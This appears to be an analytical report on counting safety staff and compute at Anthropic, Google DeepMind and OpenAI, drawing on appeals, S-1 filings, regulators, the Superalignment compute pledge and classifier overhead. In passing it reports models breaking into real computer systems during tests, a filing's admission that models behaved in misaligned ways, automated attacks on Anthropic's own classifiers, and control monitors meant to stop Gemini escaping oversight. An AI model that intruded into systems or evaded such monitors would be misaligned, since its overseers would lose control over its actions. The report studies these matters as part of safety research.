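Appeals might be a better guide, since a person is more likely to look at them. At the same five minutes each, the appeals of early 2026 would have kept about 33 people busy, compared with about four in late 2025. But Anthropic doesn't state how much of the review its staff do. A handful of people could be enough if a model sorts the appeals first and passes on only the doubtful ones, while the number could be well above 33 if cases take longer than five minutes, for example because staff read each one carefully. Some of the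 reviewers might also work for outside firms.

The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. The automatic bans may have become less accurate as they multiplied, or the reviewers may have become more lenient. Either could happen without a change in the number of staff.

Automation is likely to weaken the link between output and staff further. Anthropic reported in its October roadmap updates that it had built an automated system to attack its own biological weapons classifiers and compared it with outsiders who were paid for finding flaws. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human attempt 23 times and matched it once. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had weeks to months. By January 2027 Anthropic also wants a system that investigates possible cyberattacks with little or no human involvement.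 If it succeeds, the number of investigations could rise sharply while the threat intelligence staff stays the same or shrinks. Alignment research output may also grow without more staff, since Anthropic has already had Claude devise methods for correcting alignment failures.

### The 150 engineers

Anthropic wrote in its post of 31 August 2026 on alignment and security that it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This is the largest staff number the company has published in connection with safety. The figure does not include people who already worked in those areas.

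The move was also temporary. It was part of a push that began in early April, as Fortune (2026) correctly reported, after Anthropic decided that its defences were not keeping up with its models, which had become attractive to thieves, or with its own growing use of AI agents. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its normal work. Most had done so by early summer, so many of the 150 had probably gone back to building products by the time the public heard about them. The post appeared a month after Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* wrongly presented the transfer as current.

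Most reliability, privacy and security work is neither safeguards nor alignment research. Reliability engineers keep Claude running, and privacy engineers protect customers' data. Security engineers mainly keep intruders away from the company's systems and the models' weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) lists all three areas as destinations for the 150 staff. Fortune mentions only security, so its readers could easily mistake the 150 for safety staff.

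Some of the security work is also relevant to alignment. For example, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which hinders a misbehaving model as well as a thief. But the company hasn't published how the 150 were divided among security, reliability and privacy, so outsiders can't tell how many of them did this kind of work.

Even the security total is hard to interpret as a lasting commitment. If all 150 had stayed for three months, they would have done about as much work as 38 people do in a year. In May, despite the added staff, Anthropic postponed a deadline for its most ambitious security research by four and a half months to put the resources into general improvements instead.

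In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had also moved researchers from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, but it did not say how many. This part of the announcement drew less notice but is more relevant to the balance between safeguards and alignment. A count of people doing safeguards work in May would have had to include some of these researchers, but by August most of them might have been back in their old jobs.

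## Staff numbers at Google DeepMind

The most explicit statement of team size from any of the three companies dates from August 2024. In reply to a reader's question, Rohin Shah, one of the leaders of the Google DeepMind team working on AGI alignment and frontier safety, said that "anywhere between 30 and 50" people at the company worked on those areas, depending on where one drew the boundaries. His figure excluded other safety staff, such as people working on present-day safety or on adversarial robustness (making models resist jailbreaks and other deliberate attacks).

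Shah's estimate is good evidence for 2024. He helped run the team, explained whom he had left out, and gave a range even though he could have defended giving only the highest figure. The range is wide partly because the team had no clear boundary with Gemini Safety, a neighbouring group that did safety training for the current Gemini models.

But not all of the 30 to 50 people were alignment researchers, because the team included two groups. AGI Alignment worked on interpretability and on ways to supervise models more capable than their supervisors. Frontier Safety ran dangerous-capability tests and helped write the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks from its most advanced models. Until then, Frontier Safety had concentrated mainly on misuse. If a third of the team worked on frontier safety (a share assumed only for illustration), 20 to 33 people would have been doing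 alignment research.

### Growth before and after August 2024

The team also announced that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. Dividing Shah's range of 30 to 50 by 1.37 gives the team's size at the start of 2024, and dividing again by 1.39 gives its size a year earlier.

| Date | Narrow boundary | Wide boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2023 | 16 | 26 |
| Start of 2024 | 22 | 36 |
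| August 2024 | 30 | 50 |

The calculation assumes that the team grew at the same rate however one counts it. Shah calculated the percentages using one boundary for the team, which he called arbitrary, but he expected other boundaries to give similar results.

By these figures, the team almost doubled in about 20 months. It grew faster in 2024 than in 2023, adding 37% in less than eight months. That 37% was only 8 to 14 people, a number that a large company could hire in one successful round.

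No newer figure seems to be public. Shah and Farquhar gave no headcount in their July 2026 summary of two years of the team's work. In a companion post, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) invited applications in every area of that work but did not mention the team's size or the number of openings. Shah also gave no number in his December 2025 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, although he said that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic and OpenAI.

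The range of 30 to 50 people is best treated as a historical figure, because there is no reliable way to update it. At the earlier growth rate of 39% a year, the team would have had roughly 60 to 105 people by November 2026. But growth rates of small teams change quickly, and Shah's remark about hiring suggests that this team's growth may have slowed by late 2025. Some people may also have left the team when its frontier safety work moved elsewhere in Google.

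The team's main position paper doesn't establish how many people are on the team either. It has 30 authors, close to Shah's lower figure, but they include Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who was the team's executive sponsor, and Four Flynn, who works on security.

### Frontier safety work across Google

Shah's count would be hard to repeat, even with access to the current staff list, because much of the frontier safety work his team did then has since spread to other parts of Google.

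Google's size is probably one reason. The company puts its models into many products, while a smaller developer may have one chatbot and one service for other businesses. A protection against severe misuse has to work in every product where the model could do harm, so the engineers responsible for those products have to help build it.

For example, the safety assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, drew on work by several teams. Shah's team supplied tests of whether the model could scheme against its overseers and an analysis of how readable its written reasoning was. Partner teams had developed the methods for evaluating whether a model could manipulate people or help with cyberattacks. A headcount of Shah's team would leave out the people who developed those methods.

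Because this work is so dispersed, a team can shrink while the total effort grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team had 40 people in 2024, and ten of its frontier safety staff then moved to other parts of Google, where 50 colleagues joined their work. The team would have shrunk to 30, but the number of people working on severe risks would have risen from 40 to 90. The increase in FTEs could be much smaller, though, because many of the 50 might spend only a few hours a week on this work.

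It has also become harder to separate the team's work from that of neighbouring teams. In 2024 Shah could leave out present-day safety fairly cleanly, because his team avoided problems that were current priorities for Gemini. Those problems took a lot of effort, and the researchers thought that working on them would teach them little about future risks. The team now thinks that today's models may be similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research for progress on aligning current models to carry over.

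Deep Alignment, a newer group within the team, therefore works with the Gemini teams on the current models. One of its projects explores training a model on artificial documents to give it good principles. If the method works, somebody has to add the documents to Gemini's training and check that they don't make the model worse at something unrelated, such as following instructions. Shah told Wiblin that such side effects are common and hard to predict, and that his team now needed software engineers more than before, relative to machine learning researchers. An engineer on a Gemini team who does this checking spends part of the week on alignment work, but would have fallen outside Shah's boundary in 2024.

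Google's security department also does alignment work. With Shah's team, it has built systems that monitor the AI agents Google uses internally, and at the time of the interview it was hiring engineers for AI control. Shah expected Google DeepMind to rely mainly on control, in the medium term, to argue that Gemini would not escape human oversight. A count of his team would therefore leave out some of the people most important to that argument.

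### Alignment researchers who build misuse probes

Sorting people by team also misses misuse work done by alignment researchers. For example, alignment researchers from the interpretability group helped put misuse probes into production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the underlying research, which used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

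The researchers had to adapt a laboratory technique for use with real customers. They found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones, which real users may send when they paste in a whole program with their question. They developed ways to handle long prompts, but did not fully solve the problems of jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations. An interpretability group was an obvious source of staff for this project, but the project was still safeguards work.

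The effect on a staff count depends on how much time this work took. For example, if four members of a 12-person interpretability group spent half of one year on probes (invented numbers), two of the group's 12 FTEs went to safeguards that year. An outsider who classified the whole group as alignment would overcount alignment staff by two FTEs, or a sixth of the group. That error is tolerable for one project, but it would grow if more of the group's research went into products.

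The probes also needed people outside the group. Shah and Farquhar describe them as a complex change that touched many parts of the software that runs Gemini. Some of the engineers who made that change probably don't work in safety, so a count of safety teams would miss the few weeks or months they spent on safeguards.

Conversely, many outsiders would count the Gemini Safety group as safeguards. Its name and its position close to the product suggest this, and it has done a lot of automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make the model misbehave. But one of its job advertisements, Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, is for alignment research. The person hired would develop training methods that make Gemini "deeply safe and aligned", especially when it acts as an agent. According to the advertisement, older methods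 such as filters and trained refusals are not enough for a model that plans and acts over a long period.

### The safeguards side

Google DeepMind seems to have started serious work on jailbreaks only recently. Shah said in the interview that a year or two earlier the company hadn't even tried to stop them, because it did not think its models were capable enough for misuse to be a real worry. Safety at that time meant protecting users from harm the model caused by accident. By December 2025 the company was trying to stop jailbreaks. The number of staff working on this has therefore probably grown since 2024, but no figure is available for either date.

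Most of the groups involved are equally hard to measure. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside directory of safety research, lists a Mitigations team that bans accounts, trains the model to refuse harmful requests and defends against jailbreaks, but it gives no size for that team or any other. Publications are little help because the company usually doesn't publish this kind of work. A member of the alignment team explained in 2024 that the work is mostly the operational steps needed to put existing research into practice, which don't make good papers.

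The only recent figure is for a different group, DeepMind's AI responsibility team, which had roughly 90 people. In August 2026 several outlets reported that Google would move the team into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) put the move in early September. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) attributes the news to Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, which had seen the internal email announcing it. The figure is therefore second-hand in these articles, but it probably came from inside the company.

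The responsibility team is only partly a safeguards team. It tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which is dual-purpose work but in practice mostly concerns misuse. It also studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. This work falls outside both misuse prevention and alignment research in the usual sense, since a lonely user who becomes dependent on a chatbot may be using it as its developers intended. No public figures show how the 90 people are divided between the two subjects.

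Comparing these 90 people with Shah's 30 to 50 doesn't show that Google DeepMind had two or three times as many people on safeguards as on alignment. The counts are two years apart, the smaller one includes people who studied misuse, and the larger one includes people who study subjects other than misuse. Both leave out Gemini Safety and everyone who enforces Google's rules on individual accounts.

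According to Shopifreaks, staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. If they are right, the same 90 people could become less effective without any change in headcount. 0dev, an anonymous website and so a weak source, adds that the team would keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources, and that other teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security would stay in DeepMind.

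### Staff who belong to Google

The count also depends on whether it covers Google DeepMind or all of Google. If the transfer went ahead as planned, it reduced DeepMind's safety staff by about 90 in September 2026 without changing Google's total. An earlier reorganisation increased DeepMind's safety staff without new hiring. In April 2024, Google moved the Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind to bring them closer to where it builds its models, according to its *Building for our AI future*.

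At about the same time, Google moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety organisation and said it was investing more there in testing AI. That organisation's staff are the hardest of Google's safety staff to assign, because they serve the whole company. The same analyst might work on scam advertisements and on accounts that used Gemini to write phishing emails. The moderator counts that EU rules require would not show how much of this work concerns Gemini.

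Suppose Google had 1,000 such analysts who spent an average of 5% of their time on Gemini (both numbers are invented). One could then count 1,000 people doing safeguards work for Gemini, 50 full-time equivalents (FTEs), or zero, because none of them works for DeepMind. The FTE figure is the most informative, but only Google could estimate the share of time spent on Gemini. This is less of a problem for OpenAI and Anthropic, because nearly everyone who enforces their rules deals with the company's own AI products.

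DeepMind and its parent also split the reviews before a release. According to Google's February responsibility report (Google, 2026), a forum at DeepMind approves the release of new models, while central reviewers elsewhere in Google examine many of the applications built on them. Some reviewers sit on committees in addition to their main jobs. For example, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a council, co-chaired by DeepMind's chief operating officer, that checks projects against Google's AI principles. Adding members of such committees to the safety teams' staff would count some people twice.

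Counting only DeepMind's staff would understate the total and make safeguards look smaller relative to alignment than they are at Google as a whole. The main alignment team is inside DeepMind, though it gets help from Google's security staff, while much of the enforcement against misuse probably happens in Trust and Safety and in the teams that run individual products. Since September, a count limited to DeepMind has probably also left out the 90 people in AI responsibility.

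## What securities filings and regulators make the companies disclose

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* takes both figures from the S-1 that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October. These figures are more reliable than most figures available for safety teams, but they cover the whole company, and press coverage of the filing reports no breakdown by function.

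The SEC's rules don't require one. A company has to disclose its number of employees, and any staffing measures its managers focus on, where these are material to understanding the business. One measure Anthropic gives is revenue per employee, which Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts at more than $6.6 million over twelve months. Revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, and roughly $2.1 billion in the last three months of 2025. Dividing the sum by the staff total of 5,300 gives $6.66 million, which is consistent with the reported figure.

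Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% over the year, which implies just under 2,000 employees in September 2025. Growth this fast makes it especially misleading to combine figures from different dates. If Anthropic had 40 alignment researchers in September 2025 (an invented number), they made up about 2% of its staff. Dividing the same 40 by the later headcount of 5,300 would give 0.75% and suggest a shift away from alignment that may not have happened.

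### Compute and infrastructure

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. The company does not split this sum by purpose. It runs its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* notes that it doesn't disclose how it divides that capacity between training, research and serving customers.

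Tom's Hardware estimated how much of the $8.95 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude. It subtracted Anthropic's cost of revenue, which was $2.38 billion and is essentially the cost of running Claude for paying customers. It also subtracted the cost of free access to Claude, which it estimated at no more than $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%.

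The subtraction is reasonable, but it doesn't help much in estimating safety spending. The $5.93 billion includes experiments that test whether a model deceives its overseers, the training of the next model, and the computing power Claude uses to write Anthropic's software. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. If Claude runs alignment experiments overnight, that work adds to compute costs but not to the number of employees.

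The amended filing of 2 November added third-quarter figures. CNN Chile reports compute and infrastructure costs of $18.8 billion for the nine months to September, more than half of total operating expenses of $34.5 billion. Third-quarter compute and infrastructure costs were therefore about $9.9 billion, more than in the entire first half. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss. These interim figures are unaudited.

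Higher prices account for some of the increase. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on short-term compute, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power a team gets. If Anthropic charged each team the average price of a chip-hour, an alignment team's compute bill could have been much higher in September than in June, even if the team used the same number of chips.

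Anthropic's future commitments have the same limitation. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that they had reached $900.9 billion, mostly for compute. Nothing in the coverage suggests that the company has reserved a share for safety.

### Why the accounts hide the split

Anthropic's main cost categories are cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. None is specific to safety, and the coverage doesn't report where the company books its trust and safety costs. The table lists the most likely category for each activity, based only on what such categories usually contain.

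| Activity | Kind of work | Likely category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running a classifier on paying customers' requests | Safeguards | Cost of revenue |
| Running the same classifier on free users' requests | Safeguards | Sales and marketing, or research and development |
| Designing and training the classifier | Safeguards | Research and development |
| Reviewing flagged accounts and appeals | Safeguards | Unclear |
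| Testing whether a model deceives its overseers | Alignment | Research and development |
| Making the next model better at programming | Neither | Research and development |

A company's research and development figure can therefore combine spending on alignment research, safeguards engineering and capability work. Anthropic could move 50 engineers from classifiers to alignment experiments, or from either to improving its models' programming skills, and its research and development costs would stay the same as long as the engineers' pay did.

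Account reviewers are the hardest staff to assign to an expense category. Meta, which employs or contracts many reviewers, has listed content reviewers under marketing and sales in past annual reports. Anthropic might do the same, or it might count them under the cost of running the service or general administration. An outsider adding up safeguards costs would have to check all of these categories.

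Safeguards spending is also harder to identify in the accounts than alignment spending. Companies probably record nearly all alignment research under research and development, while they spread safeguards work across several categories. If Anthropic divided its research and development costs by topic, investors would see most of its alignment budget but miss the part of its safeguards budget that grows with the number of customers.

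Safety teams may also cost too little to be disclosed separately, because companies generally have to single out only what could matter to an investor's decision. If Anthropic had 500 safety staff who each cost $1 million per year, including equity (both numbers are invented), they would cost $375 million over nine months, about 1% of operating expenses. Anthropic did single out $2.0 billion of charges for its donation matching program, because they helped turn a quarterly profit into a loss.

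### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic discusses safety at length in its S-1, largely as a risk to the business. The first of its 88 risk factors is that its models have behaved in misaligned ways and may do so again. The company also describes strict guardrails and trusted access programs designed to block harmful uses, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The coverage gives no budget or number of staff for misuse safeguards or alignment research. It does mention a $200 million commitment to study with governments how AI changes economies and societies, but that is neither safeguards work nor alignment research.

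Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, which would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion for the first nine months. Mint points out that these customers probably include other AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers. Catching them is enforcement work, but it protects Anthropic's business at least as much as it protects the public. The estimate suggests that enforcement staff have plenty to do, but it doesn't show how many there are.

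Some of what a company gives up for safety never appears as an expense. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The company may have lost a good deal of time and later sales because of the delay, but accountants don't record lost sales.

Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a post in his newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic had a motive to understate its safety spending rather than the usual motive to overstate it, because a company selling shares may worry that investors will see such spending as lost profit. A large figure in the S-1 would therefore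 have been unusually credible. The lack of one is only weak evidence of low spending, since the company had a reason to leave it out and no clear duty to include it.

Anthropic may eventually disclose more because it is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law requires such a corporation to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. A figure for safety staff or spending would fit in that statement, although the law doesn't specifically require one.

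The reported changes in the amendments concern other matters. In the 2 November version, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" reach the point at which its safety policy for advanced models, the Responsible Scaling Policy, treats AI as dramatically speeding up progress. Rijo takes this to mean that extra safety rules could soon apply. Carrying them out would presumably require staff, but the reported text gives no number. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, gives a price range of $70 to $78 a share.

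OpenAI has no comparable public filing, because it filed confidentially and has pushed its listing to 2027. Its S-1, once public, should give total headcount and total research and development spending, but each total will probably combine the same mixture of work. Alphabet, Google's parent, has published audited accounts for two decades. It reports the cost of developing its general AI models inside a broader item called Alphabet-level activities, so outsiders can't isolate Google DeepMind's total costs, let alone its spending on safety.

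### Moderator counts under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some companies to publish staff numbers, but only for content moderation. The European Commission can designate a service as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 42, a very large online platform must report every six months how many people it assigns to moderation for the EU, broken down by language.

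Other services have only the general reporting duty in Article 15, which covers the use of automated tools and the training of moderators but not the number of moderators. That probably explains why Anthropic, which publishes a report under the Act, gives no moderator count in its overview.

ChatGPT has enough users to qualify. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an Article 42 staff count. Designation might not lead to one, because the staffing requirement applies to very large online platforms, and the Act treats very large search engines as a separate class. If the Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine, OpenAI could argue that it doesn't have to report how many moderators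 it has.

Google has had to publish counts of its moderators since 2023, when the Commission designated YouTube, Google Play, Google Maps, Google Shopping and Google Search. Reuters reported in November 2023 that YouTube had 16,974 moderators and Google Play had 7,319. These numbers are far larger than any count of AI safety staff, such as the 30 to 50 people on Rohin Shah's team in 2024, but the difference mostly reflects the size of YouTube. The moderators deal with videos and apps, and the Gemini app was not among the five designated services.

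Even a perfect count for ChatGPT would cover only part of safeguards work, because the Act defines content moderation as dealing with illegal or rule-breaking content that users provide. That includes reviewing images that users upload. The definition is a poor fit for an engineer who trains a model to refuse requests for weapons, since the harmful text would come from the model, and it excludes alignment researchers altogether. A company could therefore report a precise number of account reviewers under the Act while its alignment staff remain uncounted, and readers might mistake the difference for a sign of the company's priorities.

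### Notices from Australia's eSafety Commissioner

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can ask more flexible questions. It can order a company to explain how it is meeting the government's basic safety expectations, and can seek a fine if the company doesn't answer properly.

Such notices have produced useful staff numbers before. In response to one, X, formerly Twitter, disclosed that it had cut its trust and safety staff worldwide by 30% after Elon Musk bought the company. The number of engineers working on trust and safety fell from 279 to 55. X had to give figures for two dates and count engineers separately, which is roughly what an outsider would want from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

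Less is publicly known about AI models. In answer to a notice about terrorist and violent extremist material, Google reported 258 user complaints about suspected AI-generated terrorist content made with Gemini between April 2023 and February 2024, and 86 about suspected AI-generated child abuse material. A handful of reviewers could have dealt with all of these complaints. In October 2025 the regulator sent notices to four makers of companion chatbots, including Character.AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, and no staff count that either has given to the regulator seems to be public.

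A regulator could probably find out how many people review accounts at OpenAI by sending it a notice, because the safety expectations concern harm to users and illegal material. A notice would be less suited to asking how many researchers study scheming.

### Resources under the EU code of practice

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the most severe risks, including both the misuse of models for cyberattacks or weapons and the loss of human control over a model.

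Measure 8.2 of that chapter requires each company's management to oversee whether the people responsible for these risks have the resources they need, including staff, money and computing power. To follow the measure seriously, a company would have to know roughly how much of each it gives to managing severe risks. It would not have to know how they are divided between misuse and loss of control, because the code sets no minimum for either and doesn't require separate figures. A company that put nearly everything into classifiers might still argue that its resources were appropriate overall.

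The code also requires companies to publish little of this. They send their safety frameworks and reports on individual models to the EU's AI Office, and have to publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. No figure for resources under Measure 8.2 seems to have become public from any of the three. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to request information from developers of general-purpose models and to fine those that don't comply. It could use this power to ask how many staff and how much compute they assign to each type of risk, although the EU's confidentiality rules would probably keep the answers from the public.

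## Compute and money for alignment research and for safeguards

The best-documented case of a company setting aside compute for safety is OpenAI's pledge of July 2023, made when it was starting its Superalignment team under chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) opens with a statement that the company is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, OpenAI specifies that the period is four years and the purpose is "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend.

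A small team could lead OpenAI's plan, but it could not make much progress without a lot of compute. OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then run it on a huge number of chips to align more powerful systems.

### What the Superalignment team received

OpenAI's Superalignment team never came close to getting the 20% of computing power it was promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported their account in Fortune in May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team. They said the team got its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research,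 told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Kahn puts the team at about 25 people when it closed. This is a better measure of the team's size than Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate, which covered everyone at OpenAI who worked on AGI safety.

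Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people whose team has just closed may remember its treatment as worse than it was. But Leike made the same complaint under his own name when he resigned, writing that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began, which suggests they were not repeating an agreed story. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported, while one said the team had been short of chips from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

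The team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. This fits Kahn's account, although some of the same people may have spoken to both Kahn and The New Yorker. If the figure is a share of chips, it overstates the team's share of computing power, because older chips do less work per hour.

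### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Their wording was looser than OpenAI's own, because it left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a letter that the company would keep its promise. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), the letter described the 20% as being for "safety-related research over multiple years". Kwon added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety efforts across the company and not for one team. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) includes a 1 August post in which Altman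 also described the commitment as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company".

OpenAI has a good case that teams other than Superalignment could use the compute. The original announcement called Superalignment the company's "chief basic research bet" but also said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. If another team had used 10% of the compute to study how to supervise very capable models, that would have counted toward the commitment.

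Its argument about what the compute was for is much weaker. The 2023 pledge was for superintelligence alignment. In the announcement, OpenAI also described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on misuse, disinformation, bias and the safety of current models. That description is of the team's work and doesn't strictly specify what the 20% could be used for, but few readers would have concluded that the pledge covered misuse.

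For example, OpenAI might use a thousand chips to train a classifier that blocks instructions for making a bomb. Those chips would count towards the 20% under Altman's 2024 wording but not under the 2023 wording. OpenAI could therefore keep the later version of its promise by using the entire 20% for safeguards. Altman was even vaguer when he told The New Yorker that OpenAI would continue to run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

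### How much compute the pledge covered

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and that soon became a small part of its total. Many people misremember the pledge as a fifth of all the company's compute.

Let C be the amount of computing OpenAI could do in a year with its July 2023 capacity, and assume for illustration that capacity triples every year. Over four years, the company would have C + 3C + 9C + 27C = 40C. The table shows three ways to read the pledge.

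| Reading of the pledge | Compute for alignment over four years | Share of the four-year total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fifth of C, spread over the four years | 0.2C | 0.5% |
| One fifth of C in each of the four years | 0.8C | 2% |
| One fifth of all capacity, including later growth | 8C | 20% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the last reading, although Altman's August 2024 post, which left them out, could suggest it. Choosing between the other two is harder. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of it in the fourth. Slower growth would make the pledge a slightly larger share of the total. If capacity only doubled each year, the four-year total would be 15C and a pledge of 0.2C would be 1.3% of it.

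Leaving most of the compute to the last year would have taken a very small share of OpenAI's capacity. If the team got 1% of C in each of the first three years, OpenAI would still owe it 17% of C in the fourth. By then OpenAI's annual capacity would be 27C, so the remainder would take only 0.6% of that year's compute. This schedule would be much less useful to the researchers, who would have to wait three years for most of their chips.

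Whether 1% to 2% broke the promise therefore depends partly on how one reads the promise. In the first year, the team's compute was well short of 5% of C and far short of 20%. But if the team had kept getting 1% to 2% of OpenAI's growing capacity for all four years, it would have received 0.4C to 0.8C in total, at least twice the smallest amount the promise could mean. The period runs until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to have met its pledge. The refused requests are stronger evidence of the team's low priority than the percentage, since on any reading OpenAI had promised more compute than the team was using.

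In August 2026, Altman spoke of shifting a lot of compute to alignment research and monitoring. This is even harder to check, because he gave no amount and grouped alignment research with monitoring, which is dual-purpose work.

### The running cost of classifiers

Safeguards use compute differently, because a classifier has to run whenever a customer uses the model. Companies usually measure this computing as inference overhead, the extra computing needed to answer a request when the safeguards are on. An overhead of 10% means a company needs 110 chips to serve the customers it could otherwise serve with 100.

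Anthropic's first published classifier system had an estimated overhead of 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. The researchers estimated the overhead by applying a cost per token for the model and the classifiers to a random sample of real Claude traffic. They assumed efficient software, and the overhead would have been higher without it. They had already replaced their prototype's larger classifiers with smaller ones to save compute.

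The next version at first used even more compute, because having one classifier read the question and answer together raised the safeguards' compute use by half. Anthropic's researchers then reduced this by checking in two stages. The first stage was initially a classifier that needed little compute, and later a probe. The table gives the results from *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

| System | Computing cost of the safeguards (older system = 100%) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
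| --- | --- | --- |
| Older system, with separate checks of question and answer | 100% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.009 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 27.8% | 0.009 |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.005 |

These percentages compare the safeguards' compute with one another, not with the compute used to run Claude. The 3.5% is therefore not the overhead of the final system, which Anthropic puts at about 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4. The two figures are roughly consistent, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is 0.8%.

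The last step, from 27.8% to 3.5%, came from using a probe, which reuses calculations the model already makes. In the researchers' example, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In a month of tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier.

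The evidence that the safeguards now need less compute is stronger than the evidence that they protect better. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older system but only one in the final system, so two or three more discoveries would have changed the final system's rate a lot. Still, the final system used about one-thirtieth of the compute with no sign of weaker protection, so an outsider who measured Anthropic's safeguards effort by its compute would have seen a steep drop.

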